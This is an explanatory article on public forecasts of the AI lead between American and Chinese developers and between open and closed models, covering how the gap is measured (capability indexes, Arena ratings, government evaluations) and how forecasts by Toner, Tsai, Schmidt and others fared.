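# Forecasts of the gaps between leading AI developers and between countries, and how they fared

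## What a forecast about an AI lead claims, and how it can be scored

Since 2022, government officials, company executives, researchers and forecasting crowds have publicly predicted who will lead in artificial intelligence, by how much and for how long. Most of these predictions concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They compare American with Chinese models, open with closed models, or one company's models with its rivals'. To check such a prediction, a reader needs a scale for comparing models, a date, and a rule for deciding when one model has matched another. Forecasters often leave out at least one of these, and the choice of any of them can change whether the prediction counts as correct.

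Forecasts of an AI lead normally compare frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models publicly available at a given date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The gap between public models can therefore understate the gap between developers.

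### The gaps and what drives them

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers set during training. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Epoch AI points out that the gap between countries overlaps heavily with the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the most advanced American models are closed. A forecaster can therefore be right about open models because of what Chinese companies did.

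The gap between American and Chinese models only partly overlaps with the gap between closed and open-weight models. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, compared models on Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese model and 49 points ahead of the best open-weight one, so the best Chinese model was closed. The gaps between companies were smaller still, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all within 25 points of one another. Forecasts about companies are usually about whether a leader can stay ahead permanently, which a single leaderboard reading can't settle.

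Arguments about where these gaps will go often concern compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. US export controls, in force since October 2022 and revised since, limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, also limits how many such chips China can make. Distillation helps developers that are behind, because they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its ability without repeating all the work behind it.

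### Lag in months

A lag is the time between a leader's model reaching a capability level and a follower's model reaching it. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The lag was therefore eight months.

DeepSeek's own results showed a much shorter gap. On the tests it reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight, although the US government also has an interest in the answer, because the centre committed to its list of tests beforehand and included non-public tasks, which a developer cannot easily train for.

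Agreeing on the tests does not settle the matter, because developers release models at intervals and a follower rarely lands exactly on a level that a leader once held. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the difficulty well. It is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, built from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with GPT-5 fixed at 150. In the data that Epoch AI drew on in September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.24. No American leader ever had that score. OpenAI's o3-pro was a little below it and GPT-5 a little above. Subtracting the release dates gives a different lag for each matching rule:

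| Rule for matching V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | Point of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Next American leader below | o3-pro, 147.51, 10 June 2025 | 10.4 |
| Line fitted through the American leaders | reaches 149.24 in mid-July 2025 | 9.2 |
| Next American leader above | GPT-5, 150.00, 7 August 2025 | 8.5 |
| First American leader more than one point above | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29, 7 October 2025 | 6.5 |

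The bottom row uses the one-point tolerance from Epoch AI's own comparison of the two countries. This rule treats scores within a point of each other as equal and counts the time since the American leader was last no better than the model being compared. Depending on the rule, the same model on the same scale is anywhere from six and a half to more than ten months behind.

The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.46 to 151.23, a range equal to about three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Forecasts of a seven-month gap and a nine-month gap could therefore both be consistent with the score.

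The problem remains when the lag is measured with fitted lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) preferred lines because they treat both sides alike and follow the longer trend, but acknowledged that the result depends on the curve chosen and that a line hides sudden breaks. For Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, the blogger's provisional ECI estimate gave a lag of 4.4 months to the next model above and 5.3 months to the next below. Lines fitted to each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months, because they compare average progress rather than particular releases.

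Changing the scale affected the estimated lag more than changing the rule did. scaling01 put the same model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score from the firm Artificial Analysis. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

"A year behind" can also mean two different things: that the follower is where the leader was a year ago, or that the follower will need another year to reach the leader's current level. These figures can differ. By scaling01's trend lines, the American lead was six months looking back from Kimi K3, but Chinese models would need 11 months from the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it. The backward-looking figure is a measurement, while the forward-looking one is itself a forecast, and confusing them can make a prediction look much better or worse than it was.

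### Score gaps, and why percentages mislead

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on one benchmark or index at one date, in points or per cent. Many published score gaps come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user of the site puts a question to two models without seeing their names and votes for the better answer. From these votes the site computes an Arena score for each model, a rating of the kind used in chess. When Arena launched in May 2023 it took over the chess formula, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. If the leader is *d* points ahead, its expected share of the votes is

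1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

In March 2026 the best American model had a score of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. The 39-point difference implies a win rate for the American model of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. That figure includes ties, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the group that then ran the site, counts as half a win and half a loss. If a fifth of the votes were ties, the American model would win 46% outright and lose 34%.

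Stanford HAI reported the same 39 points as a lead of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary and only differences between ratings in the same set are meaningful. Arena multiplies its statistical model's outputs by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings, which it describes as "a purely cosmetic transformation". Without the added 1,000, the scores are 503 and 464 and the gap is about 8%, but users still prefer the leader 56% of the time. The absolute level also varies between sets of ratings. LMArena's own software, *Arena-Rank*, gives the top model a rating of 1,124 when run on a public sample of votes.

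Points on different scales can't be compared directly either. CAISI also reports its results as chess-like ratings, with V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On that scale, every 200 points triple the odds that a model solves a task, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about twelve. Arena's 39-point gap instead reflects which of two answers visitors preferred.

The gap in scores can widen even when the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year since then. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have gone from about 3.5 points behind to about 8. A forecast that the gap would widen would therefore be correct if scored in points but not if scored in months.

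The matching rule can also make two figures look inconsistent. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind closed ones in the first five months of 2026, but at 14 points a year, four months is less than 5 points. Most of the mismatch comes from a lenient test, which counts an open model as caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months, which is 7 points at that rate.

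### From a prediction to a verdict

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. For a forecast about an AI lead, they should specify the scale and its edition, which models count, how close a score must be to count as a match, and the deadline. The edition matters because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ECI of 144.60 in Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, with data to December 2025, and 146.47 in the later edition. That difference equals about a month and a half of progress at the current pace.

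The margin that counts as a lead matters at least as much. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had an Arena score of 1,400 and OpenAI's o1 had 1,405. In a single chapter, Stanford HAI wrote that R1 trailed by 5 points, that R1 had "briefly matched" the top American model, and that DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top American systems. A question asking whether a Chinese model would match the best American one by that month could have resolved either way, depending on which of these descriptions the judge used.

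The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast given as a probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a Chinese model will top a certain leaderboard by a certain date, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if one does and 0.8² = 0.64 if none does. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

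Forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Telling skill from luck requires an average over many questions.

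Forecasts of a quantity need a different minimum standard. The simplest is the no-change forecast, which predicts that a gap will stay at its present size. Suppose the lag is eight months and an analyst predicts that it will grow to twelve within a year, but it grows only to nine. The analyst got the direction right but missed by three months, while the no-change forecast would have missed by one. A forecast that cannot beat this standard is no more useful to a reader than the current figure, however well argued it is.

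Most public statements about AI leads carry no probability, so each gets one of five verdicts. A forecast is *right* if what it described happened by its deadline, and *wrong* if it did not. It is *partly right* if some of its claims came true and others failed, or if it got the direction right but the size badly wrong. It is *not yet decided* if the deadline has not passed and the outcome is still open. It is *too vague to score* if reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts. Forecasts that give a probability are more fairly scored with the Brier score, because a forecast that gave an event a 30% chance is not wrong just because the event happened.

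The claim that China is or will remain "years behind" is often too vague to score. "Years" might mean two or ten. "Behind" might refer to chatbots, the chips that run them or the factories that make the chips, and the gap might be measured backward or forward in time. If the claim doesn't specify a measure, a defender can switch to whichever one still shows a long gap, and if it has no date, they can always call a narrow gap temporary. Some such claims can still be scored. If the speaker gave a number of years and was plainly talking about models, and every available measure put the lag at that time under twelve months, the claim was wrong on any reading.

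## The measured gap between American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap in months. On its Capabilities Index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI applies its one-point matching rule to every day of the period, not only to days when a new model appeared. The lag therefore grows each day until a Chinese developer releases a stronger model, and then it drops. The average lag over all days is longer than the average over Chinese release days, when the lag has just dropped.

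The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data behind the average end in December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

The 2026 estimates on the same index stayed within the earlier range. By Epoch AI's rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro was six and a half months behind in April. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind in July, by scaling01's provisional estimate. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

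### CAISI's tests

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sit different questions. Each AI model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

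1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, giving each field equal weight. A task that every model solves does little to distinguish their abilities, so most of the difference between V4 Pro and the leading models comes from the harder tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on the three mathematics benchmarks, within four points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking challenges, it scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

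CAISI estimated that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a steady lag. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news article in The Decoder about the evaluation, claims that the gap was widening, which CAISI did not write. The claim may come from a reading of CAISI's chart, which has a separate trend line for each country.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this June release was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag shorter, at six months. The lag must have risen between the two evaluations before it fell, because V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and by mid-June GPT-5, the American model it matched, was ten months old. Measured from April, the gap would therefore have appeared to widen by early June but narrow by late June.

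### Series that give a score gap

Stanford HAI's AI Index compares the Arena scores of the best American and Chinese models. The 2025 edition put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 edition put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and said the gap "has effectively closed".

The two editions give different figures for the American lead in February 2025: 1.7% in the older one and 5 points, or 0.4%, in the newer one. The newer edition uses ratings exported in March 2026 with Arena's adjustment for the style of answers switched on, so the two probably rest on different sets of ratings. By either figure, the lead was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, and by the newer edition's figures it grew from 5 points to 39.

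Stanford HAI also wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, but its Arena figures do not show a Chinese lead at either date. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, noted in mid-2026 that Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but that none had taken and held first place.

"Effectively closed" looks too strong when the gap is roughly converted into months. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, about 7.5 points a month. If the rise was steady, the best American score reached 1,464, the best Chinese model's score, in about October 2025. That puts the Chinese model about five months behind in March 2026, close to the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI report.

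Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap between the top American and Chinese models on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the American lead had averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a lead of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, which scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. However, comparing only the top two models leaves out how many strong models each country has, and only three of the top 15 on LiveBench were Chinese.

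The Decoder noted that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had held roughly steady up to the spring of 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 entered the index in third place in July. It had fallen to ninth by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). By November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, according to Tom's Hardware, though Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime.

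### The dispute over CAISI's figure

The Decoder objected that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that the Artificial Analysis index, an independent measure, showed the gap had not widened. The concern about motive is reasonable because CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also writes the export rules on AI chips, and CAISI's estimate of the lag can be used to judge whether those rules are working.

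The comparison with Artificial Analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because a steady gap is compatible with a lag of eight months, and CAISI also described the lag as steady. Comparing CAISI's result with a non-government result for the same model is a better check. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro is less than a point below GPT-5, the same American model that CAISI matched it with.

CAISI also published results unfavorable to American models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models less cost-competitive than American ones, but it later found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. In the same evaluation, it helped the American models by switching off some of their safeguards so that refusals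 would not lower their scores. The public can't use those versions.

V4 Pro's results fit the argument that private tests are harder to train for. On the public benchmarks in CAISI's suite, it was close to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models that DeepSeek had claimed to match. V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software faults, and they scored 90% and 91% on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On an abstract reasoning test whose questions the ARC Prize Foundation keeps largely private, the scores were 46% and 63%.

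Differences in percentage points can mislead when one test is much easier than another, so the table below also gives odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for the two software tests in the GLM-5.2 evaluation. The multiples are calculated from CAISI's scores.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1%, or 2.2 times GLM-5.2's odds | 60.7%, or 2.2 times |
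| GPT-5.5 | 81.0%, or 1.4 times | 78.0%, or 5.0 times |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6%, or 2.8 times | 80.1%, or 5.6 times |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have a much larger advantage on the private test than on the public one, as one would expect if Chinese developers had prepared for the public test. But Opus 4.8 has the same advantage on both. It may be weak at this kind of translation, or Anthropic may also have prepared for the public test. Chance could also play a part, since PortBench's margins of error are about four points each for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2.

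V4 Pro did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, so keeping test tasks private can't explain every large gap. Some of the apparent difference between public and private tests comes from the kinds of task they contain. Private tests still deserve extra weight, but CAISI's suite for V4 Pro had only two of them, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks.

### Why the series disagree

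Several groups measured Kimi K3 within days of its release on 16 July 2026. Because they all measured the same model, the differences between their results come from the measures they used.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in user votes on Arena's board for front-end coding, where models build web pages. On the broader text board, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Voters can easily see whether a web page looks good, but it's much harder to judge from one conversation whether a long proof is correct or a program will fail in unusual conditions. Two models can therefore get similar votes even when one solves far more hard problems.

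Arena's scores may also reflect how much developers tune their models to the site. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers could test several variants of a model without a public record and showed that training on Arena-style data raised results on tests derived from the site. American developers can do this as easily as Chinese ones, so it could either widen or narrow the measured gap between the countries.

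The choice of tasks affects the measured gap even when a test has right answers. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 observed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model acts over many steps, while none tested cybersecurity and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

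Composite scores have the same problem because of how they weight their tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at both. This helps explain why its lag was so much shorter on that index than on the estimated ECI. The ECI depends less on anyone's opinion about which tests matter, because it uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability.

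K3 did much worse in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment also tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was the model running code of its own choosing, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 flaws and K3 on none.

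In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Chris McGuire took this assessment to mean a lag closer to six months in cybersecurity. That looks slightly too long. CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 about level on cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, which was released in February, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same tests. By that comparison, K3 was at most about five months behind. However, the testers called the results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

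Commentators who weighed all this evidence gave estimates close to the ECI figure. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated at least four months, with a median guess of six, because he expected Kimi K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

Estimates also disagree because they measure the gap in different units. At the recent pace, eight months of progress on the ECI is only about 6% of GPT-5's score, so a writer could accurately describe the same Chinese model as eight months behind or 6% behind. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between Stanford HAI's statement that the gap had "effectively closed" and CAISI's estimate of eight months. The rest comes from differences in the dates, models and tests.

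### The dated record

The table lists the main measurements in order. Each lag is for the model named or, if none is named, for the best Chinese model on that measure at the time.

| Date | Source | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Arena | 9.3% |
| May 2024 | Epoch AI | ECI | 14 months |
| February 2025 | Stanford HAI | Arena | 5 points, 0.4% (1.7% in the 2025 edition) |
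| December 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | about 8 months; average since 2023, 7 months |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Arena | 39 points, 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, V4 Pro | 8 months |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, V4 Pro | 6.5 to 10.4 months, depending on the matching rule |
| June 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews.com, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench | 6% |
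| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Estimated ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | The Business Times, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench | 3% |

An American model leads on every overall measure in the table at every date. Chinese models took first place in particular skills, such as K3 in front-end coding and, according to ChinaTechNews.com, GLM-5.2 in agentic coding. A forecast that China would lead in some area of AI by mid-2026 can therefore count as right, but a forecast that it would lead overall can't.

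The lags are also all a matter of months. The longest is 14 months, in May 2024, and no reading from 2026 is much above ten months, even under the least favourable matching rule. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, wrote of the past year's evaluations that China "is always months behind" on benchmarks of general ability.

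Both series that go back to early 2024 show that the gap has shrunk since then. The measures disagree about the change after February 2025. From then to March 2026 the American lead grew on Arena, while on LiveBench it shrank during 2026 and on the Artificial Analysis index it barely moved before K3. CAISI's estimate of the Chinese lag fell from eight months to six between two models released less than eight weeks apart. A 2025 forecast that the gap would narrow or widen can therefore be scored only against the measure its author named, or against several measures that agree.

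## Forecasts before 2025 that China would stay years behind

No measurement since 2023 has put the best Chinese models as much as two years behind the best American ones. In 2023 and 2024, though, estimates of two or three years were taken seriously, and some came from people who ran technology companies. Most of the people who gave these estimates were describing the gap at the time, but they also used them to argue about what the United States could safely do next. Those arguments only make sense if the gap was going to last, so it is fair to score the estimates as forecasts.

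### "Years, not months"

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made the fullest argument for a long lag in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, 2 June 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just warned the Senate that regulation might let China make faster progress. The three replied that Congress had time to regulate, because "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors." Chinese researchers had told them that the lag was at least two or three years.

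Forecasters who expected China to stay years behind had concrete evidence that observers overrated Chinese models. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only recorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT.

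They also gave reasons to expect the lag to last. Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research and relied on foreign chips. The three authors found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Censorship was another obstacle. Developers had only crude ways to keep a chatbot off forbidden subjects, so a cautious company would have to make its product less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked that his country's models couldn't count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

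In Asterisk's interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese labs had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, so "years" was a reasonable description of the last time they had caught up. They caught up faster with GPT-4, which a Chinese model overtook in May 2024, 14 months after its release and 11 months after the interview was published. That lag is still the longest in Epoch AI's record, where the average is seven months.

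The article was partly right, because its more cautious claim, that China "does not appear poised to surge ahead", has held. When CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Toner worked, summarised the article, it said only that China lagged, not by how many years. The number mattered to the argument, though, because rules that delayed American developers by six months could erase most of a seven-month lead but would do little harm to a three-year one.

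### The two-year estimates of 2024

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the leading American ones (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*). He was speaking on a podcast published on 3 April 2024 by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He also said that US limits on chip exports had "definitely affected" Alibaba and others.

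The headline of Le's own article left out the "possibly", and Business Today's *‘China is behind’* (2024) reported that Tsai had said "at least two years". In July, after attending an AI conference in Shanghai, a columnist for Fortune (2024) agreed with Tsai's "admission" that China was at least two years behind, and added that Chinese and American companies "aren't really playing in the same leagues". The columnist blamed the gap on Chinese developers being limited to the training data available inside the country's internet controls.

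Tsai's two-year estimate was too high, whether it meant how far behind China already was or how long it would take to catch up. When Tsai spoke in April 2024, GPT-4 was about 13 months old and no Chinese model had yet passed it on Epoch AI's index, so the lag was about 13 months. Less than ten months later, DeepSeek released a model about as good as OpenAI's o1, and so better than anything on sale when Tsai spoke. By mid-2024 a Chinese model, Yi-Large-Preview, was already ninth on Arena's leaderboard, which is hard to reconcile with a two-year gap, even allowing for the weaknesses of user votes.

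Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, changed his forecast more than once. In 2017 he expected the United States to lead for five more years and China to then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The United States still led when those five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

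By May 2024 Eric Schmidt was more confident in America's lead. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* quoted him as saying that America was "well ahead two or three years, probably, of China", which he called "an eternity". He said China's biggest obstacle was a shortage of chips. He also told Bloomberg, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, that he thought the lead would "continue for a while".

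Schmidt had reversed himself by 18 November. He told a Harvard forum that the United States was falling behind China (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). He said that limits on hardware had "worked for a while", but that Chinese companies seemed to have found enough chips anyway. According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he told Bloomberg that he had believed China lagged by two to two and a half years and was "now wrong". He named Alibaba's Qwen among the models that had changed his mind. On 15 December, in ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024), he said that China had caught up within six months and named DeepSeek.

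Schmidt overestimated China's lag in May, when the lag on Epoch AI's index was at its maximum but still ten months below the low end of his range. In November he was wrong about which country led, because the best model was American, as it has been throughout Epoch AI's record. He was right to lower his estimate of the US lead but lowered it much too far, apparently because he took a run of strong Chinese releases as evidence that China had overtaken the United States when it had only come closer.

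A less famous estimate from late September 2024 was more accurate. In the South China Morning Post's *China is a year behind US in AI models* (2024), Roey Tzezana put Chinese models six months to a year behind in text generation, a range that includes the seven-month average. The article warned that China might have more catching up to do because OpenAI had just shown o1, its first reasoning model, but DeepSeek matched o1 less than four months after the article appeared.

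### No race, or a race at a distance

Other writers doubted that China was competing at all to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people across most mental work. Their claim is harder to check than a lag between chatbots.

In 2023 Eva_B, a user of the rationality and AI risk forum LessWrong, argued that China had "neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the US" to build AGI. Eva_B gave two main reasons. The first was that training a model like GPT-4 took huge numbers of chips, which China could neither make nor easily buy. The second was that the Communist Party would not tolerate a model that might raise forbidden subjects, and no developer knew how to prevent that reliably, so one political mistake could ruin a company. Eva_B expected this political risk to keep stifling Chinese models.

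*China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 LessWrong post, gave a political reason instead. It said it was "very unlikely that China will be able to mount a meaningful challenge" in the race for transformative AI without political reform, probably including reforms to the rule of law. Chinese models came within months of the leading ones without such reforms, which counts against that reason. The forecast itself is harder to score, because it is unclear whether a model six months behind is a "meaningful challenge".

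In 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote that it was "far from obvious that there is a real AI arms race with China", and asked where the original Chinese breakthroughs were. He added that he did not hold this view strongly, since China was far away and he could not read Mandarin. In a widely shared comment, he relayed the views of Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology. According to Gwern, Hsu said that Chinese science discouraged daring work but could produce superb follow-up research once it had a clear target. Hsu also said that nobody in China wanted an arms race, because people there were confident that the country could catch up "a few years later" on anything important.

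According to the fast-follower argument, the leader funds the experiments that fail. Once its product is public, a follower knows that the goal is reachable and has some idea of the method, so it can spend scarce computing power on one approach instead of many. Toner, Xiao and Ding had described the same mechanism, comparing Chinese developers to a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. They saw this as a weakness. But a cyclist in a slipstream can stay close for a long time, so dependence on foreign research, though a reason to expect a follower not to lead, is a poor reason to expect it to be years behind.

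### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like o1 but with open weights. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and that o1 scored 79.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it reported 97.3% for R1 and 96.4% for o1.

R1's margins over o1 were tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one question, and the difference on MATH-500 is four or five problems. The scores support the claim that R1 was about as good as o1 at this kind of mathematics, but not that it was better.

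OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. R1 came a little over four months after the preview and six and a half weeks after the full release. Because R1 matched the full model on these two tests, its lag on them, as defined here, is six and a half weeks. The four-month figure is a better guide to how fast DeepSeek followed, because the preview had already shown that the approach worked. It is also close to the shortest lag on Epoch AI's broader index, which is four months. Six and a half weeks is well below any lag on that index, as one might expect when the developer reports the scores and both tests are in mathematics.

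Even the four-month figure shocked people who had expected China to be years behind. American Affairs later cited the release as an example of Chinese AI surprising America.

### The dispute over who had been wrong

Later in 2025, a LessWrong user posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, with an appendix of quotations from forum members and other writers on AI risk. The user argued that these writers had been "confidently wrong in a specific direction", had based policy advice on the mistake and had mostly not admitted it. The post led to a long, bad-tempered discussion.

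One commenter correctly objected that the quotations were about different things. One of them, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, seems to have been about which kind of AI the Chinese Communist Party would prefer for its own purposes, so scores on a mathematics test can't refute it.

A user called garrison said that he had made no prediction. This defence also holds, because he had written only that a 793-page report recommending an American race to AGI contained no evidence for a commissioner's claim that "China is racing towards AGI", and that he was not asserting the opposite. When the post's author asked what would change his mind, he gave a usable resolution criterion, suggesting a dramatic step such as the state moving large amounts of compute into projects it owned or had contracted. The post's author replied that there was a race regardless and that China might be winning it,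 which was a different question.

The same user pointed out that R1 and its predecessor V3 were impressive but "didn't advance the absolute capabilities frontier", which was correct on DeepSeek's own figures. This supports forecasts that China would not take the lead, but not claims that it was two or three years behind, because a follower can close nearly all of a gap without advancing the frontier.

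Another reply was that China had turned out to be a fast follower, "which I think everyone expected", and its writer asked whether anyone had suggested otherwise. Several people had, since Tsai, Schmidt and the Foreign Affairs article all estimated the gap in years, and even the account that Gwern passed on had China catching up "a few years later". Many people did expect China to follow, but few expected a delay of only months, so this defence is mostly wrong.

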